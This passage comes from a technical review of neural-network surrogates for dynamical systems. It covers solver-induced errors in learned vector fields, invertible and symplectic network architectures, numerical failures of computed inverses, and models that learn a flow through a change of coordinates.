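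Zhu and colleagues prove that a trained field stays close to the altered one if the fit is good. They bound the difference by a term proportional to the remaining fitting error plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of the step size h. The distance to the true field is therefore at most of order hᵖ plus the fitting error, where p is now the order of the solver. In their pendulum experiments, the error grew as h to the power 1.01 for Euler and 1.97 for the explicit midpoint rule, a second-order method. Halving the step therefore roughly halves the Euler error and quarters the midpoint error.

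They also explain why learned models of energy-conserving systems drift. Such systems have a Hamiltonian, an energy function that determines their motion. The altered equation is guaranteed to have one only if the solver is symplectic, meaning it preserves the same areas in phase space as the true flow. No explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic. When Zhu and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a frictionless pendulum with a non-symplectic solver, its trajectories followed the altered equation and drifted away from the true ones.

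The series does not converge in general, so it works best when cut off after a few terms. The proof requires smooth fields with bounded derivatives and does not cover solvers that adapt their step. Duthé and colleagues suggest that Transformers might also learn such an altered equation, but they have not tested this.

Some errors remain even with a perfect solver. Zhu and colleagues consider p′ = 1, q′ = sin(2πp/h + b), where b is an unknown constant and h is the time between measurements. The sine completes exactly one cycle in that time, so q returns to its earlier value whatever b is. Only measurements at other intervals could provide information about b.

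### Predictions for new parameter values

Learning the rate of change has an advantage beyond invertibility. In many physical equations, a parameter such as a reaction rate enters the rate of change linearly but the flow map nonlinearly. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) identify this nonlinearity as one reason models that predict a fixed interval ahead fail outside the parameter range of their training data. They derive a bound on how far such models can reliably extrapolate.

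A decaying quantity with z′ = −pz shows the effect. Over one time unit, the flow map multiplies z by 0.368 if p = 1 and by 0.135 if p = 2. A model that extrapolates linearly from these factors predicts −0.097 for p = 3, but the correct factor is 0.050. Because the predicted factor is negative, it cannot come from the flow of any ODE for z alone. The rate −pz is linear in p, so a model that has learned the rate can extrapolate exactly.

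A coarse solver removes this advantage. When trained with one Euler step per time unit, the model learns the rates −0.632 and −0.865 instead of −1 and −2. Extrapolating from these rates gives −1.097, so the Euler step again multiplies z by −0.097.

### The case for implicit midpoint and its price

Lu and Tsai recommend implicit midpoint among the one-step solvers they compare. The boundary of its stability region is the imaginary axis, so a model that fits the data perfectly decays if the true mode decays, and neither decays nor grows if the true mode is undamped. For small steps, the error in the learned eigenvalue is about −h²λ³/12.

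They tested this on a wave that moves at speed 2 and spreads with diffusion coefficient 0.01. For the longest wave and a step of 0.01, implicit Euler gave a learned diffusion coefficient of −0.0100. Negative diffusion sharpens a pattern instead of smoothing it, and sharpens finer detail faster, so a simulation with this coefficient would soon blow up. Explicit Euler gave 0.0299, and implicit midpoint gave the correct 0.0100. For a wave ten times shorter, which turns by 1.26 radians per step, implicit midpoint gave a coefficient of 0.0146 and a speed of 2.18, which have the right signs but are 46% and 9% too high.

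Implicit midpoint also tolerates longer steps before it can fold. Its new state y solves

y = x + h g((x + y)/2),

and the right-hand side changes by at most hL/2 times any change in y, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. If hL is below 2, there is exactly one solution y for each x. Exchanging x and y and reversing the sign of h gives the same equation, so there is also exactly one x for each y. The guarantee thus covers steps twice as long as for explicit Euler.

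The drawback of implicit methods is that the computer has to find each new state by iteration, evaluating the network several times per step. Zhu and colleagues note that ordinary neural ODEs avoid them for this reason.

Taking several explicit steps between measurements often requires less computation than using the implicit midpoint method. Zhu and colleagues prove that the altered equation depends on the solver's step, not on the interval between measurements. If measurements of Lu and Tsai's pendulum arrive every 0.4 time units, four Runge–Kutta steps of 0.1 restore the decay rate of 0.0099, using 16 network evaluations per interval. A single implicit midpoint step of 0.4 would keep the swings shrinking but make them about 16 percent too fast. The argument for implicit midpoint is strongest when the number of steps must stay small or a conserved quantity matters over long times.

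Even then it offers no guarantee, because real fits are imperfect. Lu and Tsai trained a network on the Lotka–Volterra equations, a predator-prey model whose trajectories are nested closed orbits. A field trained with implicit midpoint turned one of these orbits into a false limit cycle that attracts nearby trajectories. A small fitting error can do this, since closed orbits survive only if the field has no net drift inward or outward. Measurement noise can also cause drift. When they fitted one noisy trajectory of an undamped oscillator, they found a decay rate of 0.0009. With 100 trajectories, the rate was zero to four decimal places.

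### Changing the solver after training

The simplest way to detect a field that depends on its solver is to change the solver. Ott, Hennig and colleagues did this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), later retitled *ResNet After All?*, using networks that classify data by moving points along a learned field. If the field describes a real flow, a more accurate solver should give the same answers. It did for networks trained with short steps, but for those trained with long steps, classification accuracy dropped sharply when the solver changed. The critical step length between these two cases varied between data sets and was longer for fourth-order Runge–Kutta than for Euler.

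Ott and colleagues turned the test into a training method. After every 50 training steps, the method compares the model's accuracy under the current solver with its accuracy under a more precise one. If accuracy is much worse under the more precise solver, the method shortens the solver's step size; otherwise it cautiously lengthens it.

They also observed that the computed paths crossed when the step was long. Such crossings show that the solver is coarse, but not that the step is non-invertible. For example, an Euler solver that has learned the undamped oscillator joins successive points on a circle with straight lines. For a circle of radius 1, these lines come within 0.969 of the centre, so they cross the path of an oscillator with amplitude 0.98. Each step is still an exact rotation, so no two states have the same successor.

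Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues apply a similar test to forecasts in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (2022). They train a network with one step length, then plot the forecast error for shorter and longer steps. For a sound model, the error should fall as the step shrinks and level off at or below the error at the training step.

The first example is an oscillator measured every 0.1 time units and modeled with a linear network, which could have represented the true equation exactly. When trained through Euler's method, the network had a very small error at a step of 0.1 and much larger errors at all other step sizes. The formula for λ̂ explains this failure, because it gives the learned field a false decay rate of 0.05, which makes oscillations lose 27 percent of their amplitude per cycle. The network trained through fourth-order Runge–Kutta passed, since its false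 growth is far too small to see. Euler's method also failed, and Runge–Kutta also passed, on a nonlinear pendulum, the Lotka–Volterra equations, a stiff version of the pendulum and a rotating fluid flow.

Fourth-order Runge–Kutta can still produce false growth if the step is too long, as it did in Lu and Tsai's pendulum. The test can detect that error too, but only if the forecasts last long enough. At a step of 0.3, the growth is so slow that a forecast of a few swings might look accurate. Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress that a model can pass the test without having learned the true equation, and they leave out chaotic and very stiff systems.

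A modeller who never changes the solver can ignore the test, because the network and the solver step used in training together form a discrete-time model whose forecasts at that step may be excellent. But the learned vector field must pass the test if the modeller wants to read a decay rate off it or forecast at times between the measurements.

### Running a neural ODE backwards

Researchers became interested in reversing neural ODEs mainly to save computer memory. Calculating gradients during training requires the states along the whole trajectory. "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations", the 2018 paper that gave these models their name, proposed recovering those states by integrating backwards from the final state instead of storing them.

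Gholami and colleagues showed how badly this can fail with the equation z′ = −100z. A value of 1 shrinks to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in one time unit, so the inverse is as ill-conditioned as that of diffusion. Recovering the starting value to within 1 percent took about 200,000 steps. At a decay rate of 10,000, recovery was impossible in double-precision arithmetic. Gradients from reversed trajectories also led to worse image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 data set, and with one adaptive solver, training diverged almost at once.

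Even without strong decay, running a solver backwards does not usually undo its forward steps. With the oscillator's true field, an explicit Euler step forwards in time multiplies z by 1 + 0.5i, and one backwards in time multiplies it by 1 − 0.5i. Together they multiply z by 1.25, so the state comes back 25 percent too large. Undoing an explicit Euler step exactly requires an implicit Euler step backwards in time, which means solving y = x − h g(y) for the earlier state y, given the later state x. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out that the solution is unique if the step is short enough, but that finding it is slow and only approximate.

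Some solvers have an inverse in closed form. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, construct one from any one-step method by carrying two copies of the state, y and z. If Ψₕ(z) is the change that the original method makes in a step of length h, the new method computes

yₙ₊₁ = c yₙ + (1 − c) zₙ + Ψₕ(zₙ)

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − Ψ₋ₕ(yₙ₊₁),

where c is a constant slightly below 1. Going backwards, the second line gives zₙ from the new pair, and the first then gives yₙ. This works for every field and every step length, even if the original method folds. In the example with −3 max(0, z), the starting states 1 and −2 both lead to y = −2. But z is 1 in the first case and −2 in the second, so the pair still identifies the start.

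The method can therefore retrace its own forecasts, but it can't recover the past from a measurement, which gives a value for y but not for z. In the example, setting z equal to y would always give −2 as the earlier state, even if the forecast had started from 1.

The second copy also adds a second mode, which can be unstable. For a single variable, the step from one pair to the next has determinant c for any vector field, so the growth factors of the two modes multiply to c. If one mode decays fast enough, the other must grow. With Euler as the original method and c = 0.99, a mode that should shrink by about 10 percent per step comes with a false one that grows by 9 percent. The pair is stable only if the decay rate times the step size is below 1 − c, here 0.01. A smaller c would allow longer steps but would magnify errors more in the backward calculation, which divides by c.

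Lu and Tsai found the same kind of hidden mode in the leapfrog method, which calculates each state from the two before it. They fitted a decaying oscillation to 50 noisy measurements. The false mode entered with a coefficient of only 0.000008, but it grew by 16 percent per step, so the forecast eventually diverged.

In McCallum and Foster's three training tasks, the false mode did no visible harm. The reversible solver reached about the same final error as ordinary solvers and typically trained two to three times as fast, with 15 to 22 times less memory, although its forward pass requires twice as much computation. Two of the tasks used coupled oscillators and a double pendulum, which swing for a long time before they settle, so they hardly test how the solver performs under strong damping.

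## Invertible layers: coupling, residual and symplectic networks

A network can also be invertible by design, without a numerical solver. If every layer has an inverse whatever its weights are, so does the whole network, and undoing the layers in reverse order recovers the input. Cui and colleagues instead checked ordinary networks for invertibility, partly because networks that are invertible by design need more computation and partly because a surrogate usually needs an inverse only on a small part of its state space.

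### Coupling layers

A coupling layer splits the state into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and uses one part to change the other. The simplest version comes from NICE, a generative model of 2014:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁).

Here t can be any network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting t. The layer leaves x₁ unchanged, so the inverse can compute the same t(x₁) and subtract it: x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁). The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts, so that both change.

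The Jacobian of this layer is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. A network made only of such additive layers therefore preserves volume exactly. This suits the frictionless oscillator, but an oscillator with friction coefficient 0.5 shrinks areas to 37 percent of their original size over two time units, and no choice of weights can reproduce this shrinkage.

The reversible residual network, or RevNet, which Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, introduced to save memory during training, has the same limitation. Each block consists of two additive layers,

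y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + g(y₁),

and its inverse is x₂ = y₂ − g(y₁), followed by x₁ = y₁ − f(x₂). If these blocks act directly on the Brusselator's two concentrations, the model cannot have an attracting limit cycle, because a map that preserves area cannot draw a whole neighbourhood onto a curve. Multiplying the state by a constant matrix between blocks makes the determinant a different constant. That is enough for the damped oscillator but not for the Van der Pol oscillator, whose flow map enlarges areas in some places and shrinks them in others.

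Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, removed this restriction by also rescaling the second part:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and s is another arbitrary network. The inverse is

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) ⊙ exp(−s(y₁)).

The Jacobian determinant of this affine coupling layer is the exponential of the sum of the entries of s(x₁). Like that of a flow map, it is always positive and can vary from state to state.

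### Residual blocks and their inverse

A residual block computes y = x + g(x). Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, make every block invertible by keeping the Lipschitz constant L of g below 1. Unlike a coupling layer, the block can change all variables at once, but its inverse has no formula. To find x from y, one starts from any guess x₀, usually y itself, and repeats

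xₖ₊₁ = y − g(xₖ).

This always converges. Each move is at most L times as long as the one before it, since

|xₖ₊₁ − xₖ| = |g(xₖ) − g(xₖ₋₁)| ≤ L|xₖ − xₖ₋₁|.

The moves that remain after n iterations therefore add up to at most (Lⁿ + Lⁿ⁺¹ + …)|x₁ − x₀|. This sum is finite, so the sequence approaches some state x, and the error after n iterations satisfies

|x − xₙ| ≤ Lⁿ/(1 − L) · |x₁ − x₀|.

Because g is continuous, the limit satisfies x = y − g(x), so the block sends x to y. The lower-Lipschitz inequality from the first section rules out a second such state, so every y has exactly one preimage.

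This bound guarantees an error below one millionth of the first step after 21 iterations for L = 0.5 and after 153 for L = 0.9. Typical inputs need fewer. In tests on inverse problems, *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) found that 10 to 20 iterations were enough in most cases, but usually used 50 to 100 to be safe.

To enforce the condition, Behrmann and colleagues use activation functions that never increase distances, such as tanh and rectified linear units, and shrink any weight matrix whose estimated norm is too large. The estimate can be slightly too low, so they check the exact norms after training. The product of the norms is only an upper bound on the block's Lipschitz constant, so the constraint on the weights is usually stricter than invertibility requires.

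### What the residual bound costs

By the same inequality, a block with constant L multiplies distances by at least 1 − L. With L = 0.9, one block can shrink them at most tenfold. A system that contracts by exp(−5), about 0.0067, in one step needs at least three blocks, because two can only reach a factor of 0.01. The diffusing wave with k = 10, which shrinks to 0.000045 of its amplitude, needs at least five blocks, and with k = 20 it needs at least 18.

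Stretching distances takes more blocks than shrinking them. Each block increases distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, here 1.9, so stretching them by a factor of exp(5) takes at least eight blocks.

The angle each block can rotate the plane is also limited. As with the frictionless oscillator, the difference between a rotation by an angle θ and the identity has Lipschitz constant 2 sin(θ/2), which reaches 1 at 60 degrees. If every block is a rotation, each must turn by less than that, so a half turn needs four blocks. With L = 0.9 the limit is 53.5 degrees, and four blocks are still enough. With the same L, blocks that also shrink the plane can turn it by up to 64 degrees, so a strongly damped spiral can need fewer blocks than a pure rotation. Three are enough for a half turn that reduces distances to between 0.02 and 0.41 of their original size.

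The table gives the fewest layers that can represent three simple maps of the plane exactly, with no other layers between them. The residual blocks have L = 0.9, and for the two rotations, each block is also a rotation.

| Map | Additive coupling layers | Affine coupling layers | Residual blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter turn | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Half turn | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contraction by exp(−5) in every direction | impossible | 2 | 3 |

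For flow maps, the only drawback of the residual bound is that the network may have to be deeper. Suppose that the rate of change has Lipschitz constant K. Over a time s, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most exp(Ks). Integrating the difference between their rates of change then shows that the change in state over that time, as a function of the starting state, has a Lipschitz constant of at most exp(Ks) − 1. This is below 0.9 if Ks is below 0.64, so one can split any such flow map into short flow maps that each meet the condition. If Kτ = 5, eight short maps are always enough. The exact Van der Pol map, which failed the one-block test in the section on checking trained networks, can be split in the same way.

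### Networks for frictionless mechanics

The state of a frictionless mechanical system consists of positions q and momenta p. The system's flow maps are symplectic, meaning their Jacobian M satisfies MᵀJM = J at every state, where J is the matrix with rows (0, I) and (−I, 0). With one position and one momentum, this means that the map preserves area and orientation. With more variables, the map preserves volume and satisfies further conditions.

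Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *SympNets*, build such maps from layers that leave p alone and change q to

q + Kᵀ diag(a) σ(Kp + b),

where K, a and b are trainable weights and σ is an activation function. Other layers exchange the roles of p and q. These are additive coupling layers with one extra requirement: the added term must be the gradient of some function. With a single position and momentum, the requirement changes nothing, because every continuous function of one variable is a derivative.

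A coupling layer that updates a particle's momentum according to its position acts like a force. In higher dimensions, requiring this force to be a gradient matters because a gradient force does no net work around a closed loop. An ordinary additive layer preserves volume but could represent the force (−q₂, q₁), which pushes a particle around the origin and adds energy on every circuit.

HénonNets, from Burby, Tang and Maulik (2020), in *Fast neural Poincaré maps for toroidal magnetic fields*, use a different building block. With x and y as the position and momentum, it computes

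X = y + η

Y = −x + ∇V(y),

where V is a small network with a single output and η is a constant shift. The inverse is y = X − η and x = ∇V(X − η) − Y. When V and η are zero, the block is a quarter turn, so each layer applies it four times to return to the identity. Training then starts from a simple map and only has to learn the departures from it.

Burby and colleagues used HénonNets to trace magnetic field lines in devices that confine hot plasma. Their network predicts where a field line will next cross a chosen surface after going around the device. Generating the training data typically took 2,000 Runge–Kutta steps per circuit. The trained network uses none, and it preserves magnetic flux exactly, as the true map does. They note that the network saves time overall only when it makes a very large number of predictions, because training takes far longer than tracing a field line a few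 times. They also found HénonNets easier to train than SympNets, with fewer parameters.

Jin and colleagues' networks outperformed the models they were compared with on a pendulum, a double pendulum and a three-body problem, including when the data came from long time steps. Tapley (2024), in *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems*, reports designs that are often several orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier symplectic networks and need less computation to train.

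These guarantees can prevent real errors. Lu and Tsai's neural ODE turned one of the closed orbits of the Lotka–Volterra equations into a false limit cycle. The true flow preserves area when the two populations are expressed as logarithms, so a symplectic network trained in those coordinates could not have had an attracting cycle.

Symplectic networks preserve area in the plane, so they cannot represent the contraction caused by friction. Consider a map that rotates the plane and multiplies all distances by 0.61. Among linear maps that preserve area, the one with the smallest mean squared error on a disc is the rotation without the shrinkage. This fit leaves out the friction, so a rollout would oscillate forever.

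### What these networks can approximate

Restricting the layers may prevent a network from approximating some flow maps, depending on the norm used to measure the error. An Lᵖ norm averages a power of the error over a region, the supremum norm takes the largest error in the region, and a Cᵏ norm also includes the errors in all derivatives up to order k.

Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, proved that affine coupling layers, combined with invertible linear layers, can approximate any twice differentiable map with a twice differentiable inverse. The result holds in two or more dimensions, on closed and bounded regions, in any Lᵖ norm with finite p. The map's domain must have no holes or other topological complications, a condition that the whole space and every open convex set satisfy. The result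 is surprising because an affine layer can only stretch and shift the variables it changes, by amounts that do not depend on those variables. For two more flexible kinds of coupling layer, deep sigmoidal flows and sum-of-squares polynomial flows, they proved approximation in the stronger supremum norm.

*Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to neural ODEs. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) proves approximation in Cᵏ norms for coupling networks with additional inputs. These inputs could represent an operating condition, such as the voltage in the copper experiment. For symplectic maps, Jin and colleagues proved approximation in Cʳ norms with suitable activation functions, and Burby and colleagues derived a similar result for HénonNets from a 2003 theorem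 by Dmitry Turaev.

The norm used to measure a network's error matters for rollouts. An error of 1 on a ten-thousandth of a region adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, but a trajectory that enters that part can end up far from the true one. A bound in the supremum norm excludes such outliers but still allows wrong derivatives, and therefore wrong rates of decay near an equilibrium. Closeness in C¹, which covers derivatives as well as values, makes those rates accurate too, but it does not prevent frequency locking.

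All these theorems establish that a suitable network exists. They do not show that training will find it or that it will be small.

### When the computed inverse fails

A layer that is invertible in exact arithmetic may still be impossible to invert accurately in floating point. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an affine coupling layer that keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ by 0.1x₂ + 0.123456789. Whatever the starting value of x₂, each repetition of the layer makes its difference from about 0.1372 ten times smaller. In single precision, which has about seven digits, the difference disappears after roughly eight layers. The inverse multiplies rounding errors by 10 at every layer, until they are as large as the original value.

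Additive layers are safer because if t has a bounded slope, so do the layer and its inverse, over the whole space. Affine layers have no such global bound, even when the scale factors are bounded, because the effect of changing x₁ grows with the size of x₂.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested Glow and Residual Flow, two image generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow consists of affine coupling layers, and Residual Flow consists of invertible residual blocks. They passed 10,000 images from each of several other datasets through each network and back.

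| Images | Infinite error with Glow | Infinite error with Residual Flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0% |
| Places | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10 itself, however, the average reconstruction error was 0.00006 for Glow and 0.03 for Residual Flow. Glow, the coupling network, was far more accurate on images like its training data but failed completely on some images unlike it. A surrogate could fail in the same way if a rollout left the region of its training data.

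Inversion can also fail on the training data. An affine network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images shrank small input changes in some directions to 2 × 10⁻¹² of their original size, and its reconstruction error became infinite. Adding a penalty on very large slopes of the network and its inverse raised the smallest such fraction to 0.096 and reduced the error to 0.001. Accuracy changed little, from 89.1 to 89.5 percent, and training took 1.26 times as long.

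Another remedy is to limit the scale factors. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues kept them between 0.5 and 1, which made an affine network more stable, though its inverse still exploded on some inputs far from the data. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) used a tanh function to keep the logarithm of each factor between −ℓ and ℓ. In two dimensions with ℓ = 1, each layer can shrink areas by at most a factor of e, so representing a flow map that shrinks them by a factor of e⁵ takes at least five layers.

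For a surrogate, these remedies can conflict with the physics. Suppose the true system contracts deviations in some direction by a factor of 0.0067 per step, and a penalty keeps the network's factor at 0.1. The network's inverse then magnifies errors much less, but after one step the forecast retains about 15 times as much of any deviation in that direction as it should. An exploding inverse is a fault only if the network has introduced a contraction that the system lacks, because the inverse of an accurate model must magnify errors as strongly as the true system contracts them.

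Computer arithmetic also limits invertibility. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so an additive layer can add a rounded amount and its inverse can subtract the same amount, recovering the input exactly. A map that shrinks areas to a third cannot be inverted exactly on the same grid, because it has about three times as many possible inputs as outputs and some inputs must share an output. Some reversible networks store the discarded digits separately, which takes extra memory. As with McCallum and Foster's solver, the network can then retrace its own calculation, but a measurement of the later state does not include the digits needed to recover the earlier state exactly.

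### Invertible maps that no flow produces

A flow map has more structure than a general invertible map. Most obviously, a smooth flow preserves orientation, because its Jacobian determinant is positive by Liouville's formula. Swapping two coordinates is invertible but has determinant −1, so no smooth flow produces it. Coupling networks often use such swaps to alternate which coordinates they change. The coupling layers have positive determinants, so an odd number of swaps makes the whole network's determinant negative at every state. Changing the sign of one coordinate in each swap makes the determinant positive.

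Invertible residual networks avoid the problem automatically. Gradually scaling g from zero to its full size never makes the Jacobian singular, so the determinant stays positive.

Even a positive determinant does not guarantee that a map is the fixed-time map of a smooth differential equation x′ = f(x). The map that sends (x, y) to (−0.5x, −0.3y) has determinant 0.15 everywhere, and five residual blocks with L = 0.9 can represent it, with four blocks each rotating the plane by 45 degrees and one contracting it. But no smooth equation of this form in the plane has it as a fixed-time map. The flow would have to keep the origin fixed, because it carries fixed points of the map to fixed points and the origin is the only one. The map's Jacobian there would then be the exponential of a real matrix. If the exponential of a real 2 by 2 matrix has negative eigenvalues, they come from a complex conjugate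 pair and must be equal, but the eigenvalues here are −0.5 and −0.3.

Invertible maps can also be chaotic where the true system is not. A frictionless pendulum with angle q and angular velocity p obeys q′ = p and p′ = −sin q in suitable units. A single RevNet block can represent the following approximation to its flow map:

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ − τ sin qₙ

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + τpₙ₊₁.

The map is symplectic, has an exact inverse and keeps the pendulum's equilibria. Physicists call it the standard map, a classic example of chaos. The real pendulum moves along curves of constant energy and is never chaotic. For short steps, the map's chaotic orbits occupy thin layers, but when τ exceeds about 0.99, the last curves that confine them break up, and some orbits can gain speed without limit. Even at that step size, each small oscillation spans more than six steps. An invertible surrogate can therefore have computational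 chaos too. Training on accurate data would penalize this map, but the architecture allows it.

A limit cycle in an invertible model can also lock, as the rippled circle map did. *Pathologies of Neural Networks As Models of Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* notes that RevNets do not prevent the wrong bifurcations.

Giving the network the time as an input does not guarantee a flow map either. In *ODE-free Neural Flow Matching for One-Step Generative Modeling*, Shou (2026) uses a model of the form

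F(t, x) = x + φ(t)g(t, x),

with φ(0) = 0 and a limit on the slope of g that makes the map invertible at every t. These properties imply that some vector field generates the motion, but the field may change with time. For example, F(t, x) = x − 0.9tx is invertible for t from 0 to 1. One full step multiplies x by 0.1, whereas two half steps multiply it by 0.55² = 0.30. The corresponding rate of change is −0.9x/(1 − 0.9t), so x decays ten times as fast at the end of the step as at the beginning. A system whose law does not change with time cannot do this.

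Some systems need the additional freedom. The field-line map that Burby and colleagues learned comes from equations that vary periodically around the device, so chaos in the map can be real. Requiring the map to be the fixed-time map of an autonomous flow in the plane would wrongly rule out that chaos.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Few controlled studies compare invertible and ordinary networks on long forecasts, and the most carefully matched tests are on image classification. Gomez and colleagues compared RevNets with ordinary residual networks of about the same size and depth. In the largest pair on CIFAR-10, the RevNet had an error of 5.17 percent and the ordinary network 5.24 percent. On ImageNet, the errors were 23.10 percent for the RevNet and 23.01 percent for the ordinary network. Making layers reversible made practically no difference to accuracy, but recomputing them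 during training increased computation by an estimated 33 to 50 percent. These results do not carry over directly to surrogates, because a classifier need not preserve volume from input to output and a RevNet classifier contains some layers that are not reversible.

The closest test on a physical system is the fluid simulator that Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reversible GNS for Dissipative Fluids with Consistent Bidirectional Dynamics*. It represents water as up to 13,000 particles and passes information between neighbouring particles through RevNet-style blocks. They compared it with ordinary neural simulators over 300 forward steps, and also ran it backwards to find initial states. They report higher accuracy with a quarter of the parameters of two ordinary simulators trained separately for forward and backward prediction. Forward speed was similar, and backward inference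 was more than 100 times faster than searching for an initial state by optimization.

Besides being invertible, the design differs from the baselines in using the same weights in both directions and training on both, so either of these differences could account for the improvement. Invertible blocks also do not make the whole step from one physical state to the next invertible. Huang and colleagues map the physical variables to a longer list of numbers, apply the blocks, map the result back and keep only the new velocities. For example, suppose a number x is extended to the pair (x, 0). Adding the first entry to the second gives (x, x), and then subtracting the second from the first gives (0, x). Both operations are invertible, but keeping only the first entry gives 0 for every x.

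In their backward simulations, Huang and colleagues aim to recover one plausible past, not necessarily the true one, and they measure how well the backward and forward simulations agree. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy if the model is exactly invertible, because running such a model forwards and then backwards returns the starting state, apart from rounding errors, however bad the forecast was. The test can be more informative for a model that is not exactly invertible. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) trains one diffusion model to predict in both directions and applies it to simulations of an electrically conducting fluid. On 50 trajectories not used in training, the round-trip error tracked the true rollout error, both for forecasts and for reconstructions of the past.

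*A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) tested several networks of matched capacity on a double pendulum and two chaotic models of spatial patterns and flows. Models that add a change to the current state, as a numerical integrator does, had less bias, amplified disturbances less and gave more accurate long forecasts. Both invertible and ordinary residual networks have this form, so the benefit need not come from invertibility.

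Lim and Kim (2025) varied invertibility more directly in *FlowPath*. They filled the gaps in irregular time series with learned curves, using an invertible network in one version and an ordinary network in another. On 18 data sets with up to 70 percent of the values removed, the invertible version classified the series significantly more accurately. However, the task was classification, not forecasting.

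The choice of invertible design can also matter. *OPINE* (2026) compared three kinds of invertible map in a model of turbulent flow, and affine coupling was more accurate and faster to invert than residual blocks. Shou drops the limit on slopes in the version for images, because generating an image does not require an inverse.

Direct comparisons are lacking partly because many recent models use invertible layers for a different purpose. In *OPINE*, in *Predicting power grid frequency dynamics with invertible Koopman-based architectures* (2026), and in *Accelerating the Simulation of Ordinary Differential Equations Through Physics-Preserving Neural Networks* by Tagg, Frandsen and Ning (2026), the invertible network changes the coordinates, and a separate rule advances the state in time.

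## Learning a flow as a change of coordinates

If the rule that advances the state between the two coordinate changes is itself a flow, the whole model is a flow, whatever the weights of the invertible network. Let H be the network and let Ψ be a flow with a known formula, called the reference flow. The model is

Φ(t, x) = H⁻¹(Ψ(t, H(x))).

H converts the state to new coordinates, the reference moves it for a time t, and H⁻¹ converts it back. Writing Φₜ for the map with fixed t, two lines prove that steps compose and that time −t undoes time t:

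Φₛ(Φₜ(x)) = H⁻¹ Ψₛ H H⁻¹ Ψₜ H(x) = H⁻¹ Ψₛ₊ₜ H(x) = Φₛ₊ₜ(x)

Φ₋ₜ(Φₜ(x)) = Φ₀(x) = H⁻¹ H(x) = x

Two flows related in this way are conjugate, and H is a conjugacy between them.

For positive populations x, the logistic equation has the conjugacy y = (1 − x)/x. Then y′ = −y, so the reference flow multiplies y by e^(−t), and x = 1/(1 + y) converts back. A population of 0.9 becomes y = 0.111, which shrinks to 0.0248 in 1.5 time units and converts back to the correct value, 0.976.

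A model of this form gives the state at any time t in one evaluation, without a numerical solver. If H is smooth, the model cannot fold, and its Jacobian determinant is always positive. It also cannot lock onto 13 points of a cycle, as the Brusselator network did, because the reference moves all states around a cycle at the same rate, although the cycle can still have the wrong period.

### Neural conjugate flows

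Bizzi, Nissenbaum and Pereira (2024), in *Neural Conjugate Flows*, built H from coupling layers and used an affine reference, y′ = Ay + b, with trainable A and b. Its solution is a matrix exponential, which a computer can evaluate at many time points in parallel. On a four-variable model of a nerve cell, training took 44 seconds, compared with 241 for a neural ODE and 27 for an ordinary network that takes time as an input. Bizzi and colleagues report that the conjugate model was also more accurate than the neural ODE, within the training period and beyond it.

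They prove that an affine reference is enough for any Lipschitz vector field if the model has at least one extra variable. Let that variable be a clock a, with a′ = 1, and let H(x, a) = (Φ₋ₐ(x), a), which runs the flow backward from x for time a. In the new coordinates only a changes, and H⁻¹ recovers x by running the flow forward for time a.

The whole difficulty in this construction is learning H, which must represent the unknown flow for every time up to the forecast horizon. A network that takes time as an input has to learn the same thing. Adding time as a coordinate also turns each equilibrium into a straight line and each cycle into a helix, so the model no longer guarantees that a state at equilibrium stays there.

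In their experiments, Bizzi and colleagues instead feed the model two copies of the state and average the two outputs. The doubled state follows an exact flow, but the average does so only if the copies stay equal. Suppose the state is a single number x, H is the identity, and the reference flow rotates the pair (x, x). After a quarter turn the pair is (−x, x), which averages to zero, so the model sends every x to zero. Bizzi and colleagues train both copies to satisfy the equation, which discourages this error but does not rule it out.

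The affine reference failed on an oscillation that starts near an unstable equilibrium and spirals out to a limit cycle. Bizzi and colleagues tested this case with the FitzHugh–Nagumo nerve model, which with their parameter values is the Van der Pol oscillator in other coordinates. Within the training period, the conjugate model had a mean squared error of 1.4, compared with 0.00004 for an ordinary network. Both models' predictions were useless beyond that period. Bizzi and colleagues explain that the system resembles a growing spiral at first and a steady rotation later, and that a single affine flow cannot reproduce both.

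### What a smooth change of coordinates preserves

He proposed the same form independently and gives a fuller explanation of this failure. Let A and B be the Jacobians of the true and reference vector fields at corresponding equilibria, and let P be the Jacobian of H there. Differentiating H(Φₜ(x)) = Ψₜ(H(x)) at the equilibrium gives

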